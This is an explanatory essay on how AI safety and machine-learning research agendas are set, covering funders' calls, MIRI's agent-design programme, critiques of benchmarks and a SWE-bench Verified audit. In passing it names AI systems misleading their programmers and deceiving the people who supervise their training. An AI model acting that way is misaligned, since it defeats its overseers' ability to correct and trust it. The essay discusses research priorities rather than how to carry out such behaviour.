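# How AI safety and machine-learning research agendas are chosen, and whether surveys of practice should inform them

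## Research agendas and the charge that they ignore practice

A research agenda is a stated set of problems that an organisation or a field intends to work on, with reasons for choosing them. Machine learning is the study of computer systems that learn a task from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) comes from it. AI safety is the study of how such systems could cause serious harm and how people could prevent it. Both fields have far more open problems than researchers, so organisations have to choose which to work on. They base their choices on arguments about what future systems will do, funders' calls for proposals, benchmarks, expert opinion, and past accidents. Since at least 2016, critics have complained that the people choosing rarely find out first what those who build machine-learning systems work on and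 where they get stuck.

### What an agenda is for

The forum LessWrong, where a good deal of early AI safety writing appeared, collects research agendas on an index page titled *Research Agendas*. Under the page's definition, an agenda can include both the areas its writers are working on and those they would like others to work on. Some entries come from individuals, such as the researcher Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Another presents a DeepMind team's plan to train AI agents using a learned model of what their users want.

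Governments write agendas too. According to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), the UK government released one on 6 May 2025 for its AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* covers the institute's priorities, its approach to technical solutions and the risks it expects to grow in importance as AI improves. Academics often publish an agenda together with other work. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) combines one with a literature survey, and *The 2nd Workshop on Agile Practice & Research* (2026) combines a call for research with a meeting summary.

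Funders publish their research agendas as calls for proposals. *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from Open Philanthropy (a large funder now called Coefficient Giving), lists research areas with eligibility criteria and suggested projects. The section that explains why the funder picked these directions also covers threat models, which are descriptions of who or what could cause harm, how, and with which abilities and access.

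Once an agenda exists, hiring tends to follow it. AISI has advertised for people with hands-on AI research experience whose ideas fit none of the workstreams in its current agenda, and promises to contact them if a suitable role arises. This is fairly generous, but it still means that by default these people have to wait.

Research agendas also attract funding. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects of its Alignment Project, a grant fund that had reached £27 million. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, a call from the funder Schmidt Sciences, offers grants in two tiers, one of up to $1 million and the other from $1 million to more than $5 million, for work on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from the most capable AI systems.

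An agenda also determines, less visibly, what counts as a result. AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the Alignment Project to two challenges. One is to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if the systems attempt them, and the other is to design systems that do not attempt them. A researcher who showed that most companies never check a model's behaviour after release would have learned something about AI risk, but the finding might not count as progress on either challenge. Machine-learning researchers often decide what counts as a result by using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. A higher score counts as a result, but an improvement that nobody can score is less likely to be accepted as one.

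### Four kinds of evidence called surveys

Here, a practitioner is someone who builds, trains, deploys or maintains machine-learning systems, in industry or in research. Many studies use a narrower definition. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers studies of industry practitioners such as software engineers and data scientists. It excludes studies whose only participants were end users or other non-technical people, and studies that dealt only with data scientists' modelling work. The second exclusion made sense for a paper about software products, but a safety researcher would probably want to hear first from the people who train the models.

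The word "survey" covers four kinds of evidence, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

A survey of practice is a systematic study of what practitioners do, use and struggle with, through questionnaires, interviews or records of their work. Nahar and colleagues pooled 50 such interview and questionnaire studies, with over 4,758 participating practitioners in total.

A survey of expert opinion covers what specialists believe, forecast or think should take priority. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked AI safety experts a standard list of questions, including whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and what people would have done to prevent one.

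Literature surveys describe what researchers have published. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) sorted 95 studies by their authors' employers and found that 82 came entirely from universities and research centres and 13 from collaborations with companies, leaving none from companies alone.

Records of use are the traces people leave when they use a system deployed outside the team that built it. RealityTest, a benchmark that AISI announced in June 2026, comes close to drawing on such records because it is based on how real users try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, in five languages and in both text and speech.

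The same person can supply more than one kind of evidence. An engineer who describes how her team tests a model is giving evidence about practice, but if she then puts a probability on human extinction, she is giving expert opinion. A review of papers can show that researchers neglect a topic, but not that practitioners need help with it, because the practitioners may never have written anything down. The work of Nahar and colleagues is a review, but the papers it covers report what practitioners said in interviews or questionnaires, so in this dispute it belongs with surveys of practice. They note that most earlier reviews in their area covered academic papers that proposed solutions.

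### The criticism and its targets

Nobody seems to have written a standard version of the criticism that research agendas ignore practice. An early and rather tangled version comes from a LessWrong discussion of AI•ON, which its website, *ai-on.org*, describes as an open community for drawing attention to important but under-appreciated research problems. A user called morganism had posted a link to AI•ON on the forum. GreaterWrong (2016), an alternative website for reading LessWrong, dates the post 18 October 2016 and lists 17 comments.

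In the discussion, one participant dismissed the views of most AI researchers on AI risk because they had never studied it. A sceptic replied that most AI safety researchers had never studied practical AI research, and asked why anyone should listen to them. The first participant answered that machine-learning researchers work with real problems and real data, whereas safety research had little or no overlap with current machine learning. The statement closest to the critics' charge therefore came from someone defending the concern about AI risk, who meant it as a reason to discount the machine-learning researchers. The participant did not really answer the sceptic and, if anything, conceded the point. Another comment described the forum's disconnection from everyone else as part of the problem.

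The critics' argument can be made more strongly than it usually is in forum comments. Any method for making AI safer has to be used by the people who train and run AI systems. A tool that checks a model's outputs after release is of little use to a team with no monitoring to connect it to, and a new pre-release test is of little use if the schedule leaves no time to run it. Even an agenda that starts from threat models of future systems therefore depends on beliefs about how people work now. Whether teams monitor their models is easier to check than a belief about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which a questionnaire cannot test. Critics complain that safety groups do not bother to check how teams work.

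Some evidence of how one funder chooses its research agenda comes from MATS, a training programme that places new researchers with mentors. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists tasks a trainee at the funder might take on. One is writing a section of a future call for proposals, which usually involves long literature reviews and gathering views from many outside people. In the terms used above, this combines a review of papers with expert opinion. Some of the outsiders may well be practitioners describing their own work, so the list is weak evidence that nobody consults practice, but better evidence that nobody is required to do so systematically.

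The 2016 picture of two separate fields is also out of date. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the news site Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, as "very fringe". But Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that safety research is now gaining ground in ordinary computer science departments. The request for hands-on experience in AISI's advertisement suggests that safety organisations employ people who know machine learning first-hand. Such people are less likely to hold wild beliefs about practice, but they still know mainly the teams they have worked in, and the critics are asking for broader knowledge.

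The description of safety groups as reasoning from far-off systems is also too broad. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post, argues that almost nobody in AI safety works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and names only a handful of groups that do, though its writers are unsure where to draw the line. If they are roughly right, the charge fully applies to only a small part of the field, and most safety researchers are closer to the critics' other target.

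The other target is the empirical research group, which runs experiments on systems that already exist. Critics say such a group studies the present but follows benchmarks and publication instead of need. Someone builds a benchmark out of tasks that a computer can grade. Researchers work on those tasks because they can show a score, reviewers accept the papers because the score went up, and the next group starts from the same benchmark, all without having to consult practitioners.

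*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) quantifies the complaint by matching 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, against all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. It found that agent development leans heavily towards programming, while most human employment and economic value lie elsewhere. This is good evidence that benchmark builders do not sample the world's work evenly, but it does not settle whether they should. Programming may be the sensible place to start, since a computer can check the answers, and a count of jobs does not measure what machine-learning practitioners struggle with.

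The mismatch also appears within programming. Drawing on earlier work by Yu and colleagues, *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* reports that academic research concentrates on code tasks whose outcomes can be checked automatically, while companies that adopt the tools also have to deal with requirements, migration from old systems, reliability, legal compliance and who owns the code. A small public benchmark cannot fully reproduce a million-line codebase with private dependencies and an ageing build system.

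This argument has gone on longer in software engineering. Nahar and colleagues write that academic research is often criticized for being far from the needs of industry practitioners. *How Software Engineering Research Overlooks Local Industry* (2026), written from the standpoint of a smaller economy, adds that practitioners have many free sources of information and rarely consult research papers. It also argues that researchers who dismiss the flood of AI papers as "slop" are rejecting work on one of industry's most pressing problems because it does not interest them.

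The example of agile development, a family of methods for building software in short cycles, offers the critics weaker support. *The 2nd Workshop on Agile Practice & Research* describes a time gap, because industry often changes faster than academics can study it, and a transfer gap, because findings do not reach practitioners in a form they can use. But it also describes a theory gap, because much agile research has limited theoretical grounding. More surveys of practice would not give that research a stronger theoretical basis.

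### Four claims inside one complaint

The criticism bundles together four claims, and a person can accept some of them without the rest.

1. The no-study claim: people set the agendas of AI safety and machine learning without systematic study of practice.
2. The gap claim: practice differs from what researchers assume.
3. The detection claim: surveys can detect the difference reliably.
4. The priority claim: knowing about the difference should change the agenda.

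Whether it is true that practice has not been studied depends on the field. The claim looks wrong for responsible AI, the neighbouring field concerned with the fair, safe and accountable use of AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of industry practitioners, from 2019 to August 2025. Despite these studies, a gap between research and practice remains. Companies increasingly adopt toolkits, guidelines and documentation methods, but the review still finds too few versions suited to particular products, industries and stages of development.

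The claim that researchers' assumptions differ from practice needs more care than critics usually give it, because researchers rarely write those assumptions down. A narrow benchmark might reflect a false belief about practice, or its builders might know it is narrow and use it because it takes few resources. A survey could correct only the false belief.

On detection, *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* warns that obtaining proprietary data from companies is not enough. A study of whether AI tools help programmers also needs to include comparison teams or periods, account for experience, and measure what happens to the code later, including the suggestions that programmers rejected or undid. A questionnaire about current habits needs less, but, as in agile research, the habits may have changed by the time the results appear.

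Only the priority claim would change what anybody studies, and it does not follow from the other three. Suppose a safety group can take on only one project. It could develop a method for controlling future AI agents, which it values at 10 on some scale of harm prevented, or a tool for monitoring today's models. It values the tool at 2 because it believes, without having asked, that most teams already monitor their models. Suppose also that most teams actually do no monitoring, that a competent survey would reveal this, and that the tool is really worth 8. The no-study, gap and detection claims are then all true, but the group should still choose the control method because it is worth more. In decision theory terms, the survey's value of information is zero because no result would change the choice.

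Now suppose the control method is worth 6. The group's false belief about monitoring leads it to choose the wrong project, and a survey would correct the choice. The facts about practice, the group's ignorance and the quality of the survey are the same in both cases. Only the value of the alternative differs, and the survey does not measure that. A critic therefore also has to identify an item on a real agenda that is there because of a belief about practice, and that another item would replace if the belief turned out to be false.

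Nahar and colleagues chose their method partly because counting how often practitioners report a challenge gives a sense of its priority. Frequency is a reasonable guide for people who want to help practitioners with their current work, but a much weaker one for a group trying to prevent rare disasters, since a common problem may do little harm or already attract plenty of commercial effort. Defenders of the safety agendas would add that the systems they worry about will differ from anything practitioners work with today.

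## How AI safety organisations and their funders choose problems

Even someone who is sure that future AI systems will be unlike today's has to turn that belief into research that can start now. Safety organisations usually do this in four steps. They describe a threat model, identify the conditions necessary for the harm, look for a technique that would remove one of those conditions, and pick a project that might produce the technique. They can complete all four steps without consulting practitioners, although beliefs about practice can influence any of them.

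### A worked example: highly reliable agent design

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, was among the first groups to argue at length that AI could threaten human survival. In a research programme called "highly reliable agent design", MIRI sought a complete and principled description of how an agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) should reason and decide.

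The threat model behind the programme is an AI system that pursues something its builders never intended and has become too capable for anyone to correct. For this to end in catastrophe, the builders have to make an early mistake that affects what the system aims at, and miss it until they can no longer correct it. MIRI's staff thought this quite likely as long as nobody could say what good reasoning in a machine consists of, because designers would then have to guess the answers to many basic questions.

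Nate Soares, MIRI's director at the time, compared the mistakes he feared to a decision from the early 1970s about the programming language C. Its designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. The decision looked like a detail, but it was still a major source of security holes decades later. Soares thought that not every flaw would be fatal, and that a seriously flawed system would more often fail to work or misbehave so obviously that its developers would know not to release it.

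On this argument, designers lack a theory of reasoning that they could check a system against. MIRI split the theory into parts and turned them into projects. One project, on logical uncertainty, concerned facts that follow from what a system already knows but would take too long to work out. For example, a system with a formula for pi could in principle calculate the billionth digit, so under ordinary probability theory the probability that the digit is 7 must be either 0 or 1. But a real machine may have to act before it finishes the calculation, and a reasonable estimate would then be about one in ten. MIRI wanted rules for assigning such probabilities. Its other projects included how to make decisions that other agents can predict, and how a system could trust a more powerful one whose reasoning it cannot reproduce.

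MIRI's projects are less closely tied to threat models than the four steps imply. Soares explained that MIRI had no particular accident in mind that would result from not understanding logical uncertainty. MIRI chose the problem because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will face it, and because a solution should help with many kinds of failure.

This confused Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy and reviewed the programme in 2017, because Soares had also said that MIRI often concentrates on failures it can foresee. MIRI's side answered that foreseeable failures, such as a system with an incentive to mislead its programmers, influence all its choices, but that the problems on its agenda don't usually correspond one to one with particular failures. This is coherent, and basic science often works the same way. But it leaves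 funders with little to check, because they cannot ask whether a particular failure is likely and whether the project would prevent it.

Supporters defended the programme with arguments and with examples of basic theory, such as Turing's and Shannon's, that later became useful to engineers. Neither side of the exchange cited a study of practitioners.

### Dewey's review for Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy had given MIRI a grant while expressing strong reservations about its research, and Dewey later explained his own thinking about that research. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write more detailed cases for it, but none persuaded them or seemed to capture MIRI's view very well. He therefore used the simple argument that people who do not understand what they are building will make mistakes.

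He agreed that some advanced systems would pass a point after which nobody could intervene, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that existing formal theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, including AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent with unlimited computing power. But he doubted whether better theories of that kind would ever help anyone build a machine.

Dewey looked for cases in which someone had used a complete formal description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one, and found none. Two very accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought this a much weaker benefit than MIRI claimed. This search is the closest his review comes to evidence about practice. It relied on conversations and his own reading, so a systematic survey of what builders use might have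 found cases he missed. But such a survey could hardly have settled the matter, because much of the probability he gave to the programme came from the chance that advanced AI would look quite unlike today's, and he did not know how to get much evidence about that.

The programme also had few admirers among AI researchers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student had reviewed five of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, alongside its own technical advisers. Based on the reviews, the funder tentatively concluded that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. Dewey considered whether MIRI's unusual style and its position outside the universities explained the reviewers' lack of enthusiasm. He thought these factors did explain why few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he rated highly as philosophy. But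 a handful of philosophers had evaluated that work seriously, and he could rely on their judgement. He had nobody comparable for agent design.

He preferred an approach he called "learning to reason from humans", which drew heavily on the writing of the researcher Paul Christiano. Developers would train a system directly to reason in steps that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that humans endorse. Christiano had argued that the system would not need a perfect model of human values. Even a vague model would include the fact that people do not want to be killed, and a system that starts roughly right would ask before doing anything drastic.

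Dewey put numbers on these judgements, with question marks beside them. He gave about 25% to the formal theories applying to advanced AI at all. Taking the lack of advocates into account too, he gave about 20% to a mature version of the programme significantly helping people build aligned systems, if relatively little other alignment research took place. Because other research would take place, and he was about 75% confident that it looked more promising, he lowered his estimate to around 10%. He shows no calculation linking these figures. He also counted the optimism of MIRI's staff, whom he respected, as evidence against a very low estimate.

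Whether a 10% chance of significant help justifies a lot of money depends on what else the money could do. Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who know both machine learning and its risks well, and agent design was a poor way to do that. But other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, and MIRI could have used more money. He concluded that the programme deserved enough support to keep producing evidence about its value. MIRI's existing size seemed about right to him for that, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

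One commenter objected to Open Philanthropy's choice of advisers. For its earlier MIRI grant, it had used Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The commenter pointed out that all four had a machine-learning background or favoured an approach to alignment based on machine learning. For a grant to OpenAI, where two of the four worked, the funder did not seem to have found advisers who might be equally critical of the recipient. Another participant replied that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach, and that it was hard to think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better. The commenter then named eight contributors to a forum on agent foundations, the wider field that includes MIRI's programme.

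The complaint matters because Dewey described the advisers' assessment as probably his single biggest piece of evidence about how researchers saw the programme. In a survey, this would be a fault in the sampling frame, the list or channel a researcher uses to find people to ask. The fault does not show that the advisers were wrong. A survey of practitioners would not have fixed it, since people who build machine-learning systems for a living share the same background and would probably have skewed the evidence further in the same direction.

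Dewey correctly expected systems built with machine learning to matter, and training on human judgements has become a standard tool. His preferred approach was more ambitious, but it has the same weakness. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy warned that sufficiently capable systems could defeat training on human feedback by deceiving the people who supervise them. Eight years after Dewey's review, the same funder was paying researchers to study when human approval stops being a safeguard.

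### Scoring research that already exists

In 2020, Andrew Critch scored ten research areas in which people were already publishing, rather than deriving new projects from a threat. He had spent two years on a long agenda, written with David Krueger, about existential safety, meaning the prevention of AI risks as grave as human extinction. He gave each area scores out of ten for how much contributions to it help existential safety, how much someone thinking about existential safety would learn from it, and how neglected it was in 2015, was in 2020 and would be in 2030. He also sorted the areas by how many humans and AI systems they involve. He did this work partly because he worried that alignment research usually deals with one person and one AI system, while the dangers come from many of each.

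Four of Critch's ten areas show the range:

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 / 2020 / 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 / 3 / 1 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 / 8 / 7 |
| Interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) | 8 | 6 | 8 / 6 / 2 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 8 / 7 / 5 |

Agent foundations, which includes the work Dewey reviewed, gets the highest educational score on the list. Critch illustrates why with an example. Suppose people carry out an AI-related operation a million times and want none of them to cause a disaster. If each operation is independently safe with probability *p*, then all of them are safe with probability *p* to the power of 1,000,000. For even a 55% chance that all million are safe, *p* has to be at least 99.99994%. A thousand successful operations can't establish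 that, particularly if conditions change afterwards, so Critch thinks people need to understand the basic building blocks of decision-making very well.

However, a company that knew exactly how people make decisions could use that knowledge to manipulate them, so he gives agent foundations only 3 for helpfulness. He recommends applying the field's results to areas such as fairness and accountability.

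Critch scores accountability highly because he thinks the main use of technical research is to show in advance that a future demand on AI companies is feasible. A company can plausibly call a demand unrealistic while the necessary methods are ten years away. That becomes harder once researchers have published a working method, which lawmakers or professional bodies can then cite. Critch supports this claim about how companies and governments behave with reasoning and an example from Twitter, whose civic integrity policy he reads as partly a response to pressure from its own employees.

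Critch calls his scores "entirely subjective" and reports no survey of practitioners behind them, though others can check his forecasts for 2030. His prediction that interpretability's neglect score will fall from 6 to 2 looks plausible so far, since seven of the 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call are listed under model transparency.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) stayed closer to existing machine-learning research but chose problems by analysing risk. They looked for cases where more capable systems would be less safe, or where safety problems would otherwise get harder within the decade. They treated risk as the product of a hazard's prevalence, exposure to it and the harm it does. With a wet floor, for example, a fan reduces the hazard by drying the floor sooner, a warning sign reduces exposure by keeping people away, and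 young adults are less likely than the elderly to be seriously injured.

The four problem classes correspond to different ways of reducing the risk. Robustness makes a system less vulnerable to unusual events and attackers. Monitoring reduces exposure to hazards by helping people spot them, including model abilities the developers did not know about. Alignment is meant to stop the system from creating hazards itself. "External safety" deals with dangers in the system's surroundings, such as insecure computers and poor decisions by the institutions in charge.

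An appendix then rates 12 problems within these classes from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability, which is how much progress researchers can expect for their effort. Importance depends on whether progress would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and problems linked to the more plausible permanent catastrophes get a three. Detecting anomalies, meaning inputs or behaviour unlike anything the system has encountered, gets three for importance, two for neglectedness and three for tractability. Working out what humans ought to value gets only one for tractability. Hendrycks and colleagues call the ratings a rough sketch and warn that if everyone followed them, the neglected problems would soon be overcrowded.

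They don't describe a study of practitioners either, although some of them, such as Nicholas Carlini at Google and John Schulman at OpenAI, were practitioners themselves. The paper does use evidence from practice, which it takes from companies' own accounts. For example, it cites a Tesla presentation for the claim that vast amounts of driving data have not made cars safe in unusual road situations. A company's presentation is useful evidence that a problem exists, but it cannot show how common the problem is elsewhere.

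Their measure of neglectedness has a similar gap. A problem gets the lowest mark if it is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, and the highest if few related papers appear there, so a problem that hundreds of engineers work on without publishing would look neglected.

Critch counts commercial effort, so the two procedures conflict over robustness. He thinks robustness to changing conditions will never be neglected, because companies need it before they can sell AI products. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that companies have a reason to make systems partly robust, but say companies have little incentive to prepare for rare events outside their experience. Both are beliefs about what companies do, and neither side checked them. People who maintain deployed systems could say how much of their time goes into common failures and how much into events nobody has yet seen,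 and their answers might well change the neglect score. The helpfulness score would probably stay the same, since Critch also thinks the area pays too little attention to settings with many AI systems and institutions.

### Whether the field selects for easy problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, worries about procedures that reward tractability. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he argues that most AI safety researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on instead of those that must be solved for humanity to survive. He calls this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a street lamp because that is where the light is.

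Wentworth explains the pattern mainly by selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence available to humans is misleading. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a human can judge between them. He has some small results to show, feels encouraged, and gets more funding. Nobody can easily measure how much either project helps humanity survive, so the researchers who stay on a problem are those who can show progress.

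Some made-up figures show how strong the effect could be. Suppose 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 80% of the first group gives up but only 20% of the second. After two years, 2 people are left on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones. This result doesn't depend on the value of the problems, so selection would concentrate researchers on the easy ones whether or not those were the right ones to work on. Wentworth accepts that they could be.

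He thinks selection works on companies too, because the head of an AI company who wants to build powerful systems quickly will tend to adopt the views of whichever safety thinker is easiest to reconcile with that goal. Individuals, he says, tend to glimpse the core of a problem, see no way in, turn to something easier and find a justification afterwards. He blames this on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which bring in fairly typical science undergraduates, and he would prefer people with roughly the technical skills of a postdoctoral physicist.

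*The Field of AI Alignment* assumes that most of the field is streetlighting and links elsewhere for the arguments. Wentworth describes its account of researchers' thinking as speculation. A study of AI safety's own practice could test part of the theory fairly easily. It could use records of work to follow several years of entrants to training programmes, and check whether those who started on harder problems left or switched more often.

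One reply to *The Field of AI Alignment* compares Wentworth with the linguists and vision researchers who insisted for years that neural networks could make no real progress because they missed the true essence of language or understanding. Work that does not appear to address the core of a hard problem can still make progress on it. Wentworth answered that he minds less about the quantity of poor work than about poor work being the most successful, and that useful work should still be relevant once other parts of the problem have changed. The critic pointed out that the ideas that succeeded in language models were unfashionable too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and hardly anyone noticed the paper that described how performance improves with scale.

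In this exchange, Wentworth conceded that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Interpretability is a large part of current safety research, so the claim that the field has gone astray applies to noticeably less of it than the original essay implies.

Another commenter complained that he was far too confident about Alice and Bob. The known objections to both of their research topics concern worst cases, and people often give up on gradual improvement at the first apparent obstacle. Others objected that the alternative, theoretical work, seldom gives clear signs that it is heading towards anything useful, and that if good work can stay unintelligible for years, a funder has no obvious way of telling it from bad work. Dewey had faced that problem with MIRI. One participant who admired MIRI's early work added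 that the institute had engaged too little with earlier research, and that when it more or less declared defeat, many people dismissed the whole theoretical approach.

Wentworth and the critics who want more surveys both think that habit and convenience shape research agendas, but they favour opposite remedies. Wentworth would probably expect a survey of practice to make matters worse, because practitioners can report only the difficulties they have met, and most of those will be in areas that are already easy to study. The selection story also applies to his side, because a theorist who never has to produce anything testable can work for years without finding out that the important problems are elsewhere.

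### What recent calls for proposals rest on

Funders decide how long researchers can keep working, so the evidence they use matters. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals set aside roughly $40 million over five months for 21 research areas. The funder drew up the list with its technical advisers, marking its favourite topics with a star and topics that would face a higher bar with a dagger. The topics marked with a dagger included entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence and conceptual work on risks from powerful AI.

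Unusually, the funder admitted in the call that its list leaned towards areas its grant evaluators already knew, and it did not claim that the list contained the most important ones. Applicants could propose something else, but projects on the list had priority. The funder also warned that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to its two motivations: keeping AI agents of near-human ability under control, and finding techniques that still work on systems far beyond that level.

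One starred topic shows how a threat model can lead to a project. The threat is an AI system that behaves terribly only in situations that are rare before release and common afterwards. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a billion queries. A million test queries would have about a 0.1% chance of turning up at least one such answer, while a service that handles a billion queries a day would produce one a day on average. Random testing is therefore nearly useless against this threat, so the call invites projects that try to develop a way of estimating very small probabilities from the model's internal structure.

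That derivation assumes that, in practice, conditions in testing differ from conditions in use. This is surely true to some extent, but which methods would help depends on the size and kind of difference. Records of use, or interviews with the teams that run pre-release tests, could show both. The call supports its motivations with published research and the judgement of its advisers.

The funder now called Coefficient Giving made more than $150 million in technical safety grants in 2025, according to MATS. Trainees at the funder may assess a project's importance, neglectedness and tractability, and interview outside experts to do so. The programme officers who guide them have research experience. Jake Mendel was a research scientist at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Max Nadeau worked on robustness and interpretability. Their experience makes them better judges of proposals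 in those areas, but such experience can also bias a list of research priorities towards what its evaluators know.

When its Alignment Project fund stood at a little over £15 million, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said in the project's published agenda that it had deliberately chosen areas it thinks the safety community underrates. That is a sensible aim for a funder, because money does most where others are not spending it. Whether the community underrates an area is a question about its members' opinions, so a survey of experts could answer it.

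The resulting questions still favour familiar topics. UK AISI acknowledged that many of its alignment questions concern debate and other ways for people to oversee systems more capable than themselves, and promised to cover other areas in the same detail. It also referred applicants to lists of problems by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. UK AISI says expert advisers guide the project's research focus. They include Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, and Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University who favours provable guarantees of alignment.

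Some of the people who advise AI safety organisations and funders build or train AI systems, so their advice may include a fair amount about practice, at least in the places they know. But when funders and laboratories consult each other's lists of research problems, the same idea can appear on several lists even though only one argument supports it.

The agenda then influences what researchers propose. UK AISI judges initial applications on five criteria, the first of which is relevance to the project's objectives, and it particularly welcomes proposals in its priority areas. AISI had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but later announced on *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had designed a project around the priority areas would have had to find other funding.

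Schmidt Sciences also relies on specialists, and describes its agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), as informed by experts in academia, industry and nonprofits. Including industry is a step towards the critics' position. How much this helps depends on whether the funder asked the industry experts what their teams do and where they get stuck, or what they think researchers should study.

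The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, from May 2025, used similar evidence on an international scale, combining a literature survey with expert opinion. It came out of a conference in Singapore the month before, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and started from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific literature backed by 33 governments. It sorts technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Agreement across so many countries is useful, partly because it makes cooperation easier, but people who have read the same literature can share its blind spots.

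Accidents can also change priorities. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that strong safety rules almost always follow a catastrophe, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how competition undermines safety. Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep pace with its rivals, and it pressured inspectors. Two crashes within five months then killed 346 people. An inquiry into such a disaster can reveal more about working conditions than a questionnaire would, because investigators can demand documents and make people account for particular decisions.

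However, a research agenda based on accidents can address a problem only after somebody has been harmed, and after the irreversible disaster in MIRI's threat model there might be no inquiry to learn from. Accidents are also a biased sample of failures. They over-represent those that are sudden and easy to trace, and leave out the many occasions on which an engineer noticed something odd and fixed it before release. Interviews with practitioners could recover some of those near misses, provided that people felt able to talk about them.

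## How machine-learning research settles on its problems

Machine-learning researchers can take a problem from a benchmark, so they rarely need an accident or a threat model to find one. A benchmark comes with a task, a score to beat and other researchers who will understand the result. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that benchmark datasets are central to the field because they coordinate researchers around shared problems and measure their progress.

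### The benchmark cycle

To create a benchmark, somebody picks a task, collects examples and writes a rule for scoring the answers. Other groups then build systems and report their scores. A busy reviewer can quickly see whether a paper beats the previous best, so a higher score becomes an easy reason to accept it. The next group picks the same benchmark because reviewers will know how to judge the result. Researchers move to a newer benchmark when somebody finds that the test is faulty or when it becomes saturated, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that the differences mean little.

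A common test is useful because it prevents each group from reporting only the examples on which its own method does best. But only the people who define the task really have to think about why it matters. Those who compete on it later can justify their choice by pointing to the earlier scores.

Researchers in the field have long objected to this. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) criticized a "hyper-focus" on benchmark datasets, especially those in the UCI archive, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. It said the archive had helped the field enormously but had also drawn too much effort towards predicting categories and numbers, at the expense of other problems. It also quotes Jaime Carbonell, who wrote in 1992, when he was editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, that researchers were measuring accuracy on the standard Irvine datasets without regard to performance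 on any larger task.

### SWE-bench Verified

A recent example from programming is SWE-bench, released in 2023, which tests whether an AI model can fix problems in real software. Each task is a reported problem that a programmer had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. Two sets of tests, which the model cannot see, then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

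As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts, the company then found that some tests rejected correct fixes and some reports were too vague to act on. In 2024 it asked software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. Scores on this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

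By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were at fault, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details missing from the task description. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include. One such task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

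The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had found hard, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If those 82 were impossible and all the others were sound, a model working only from the report and the code could score at most about 84%, and the best score was already within about three points of that.

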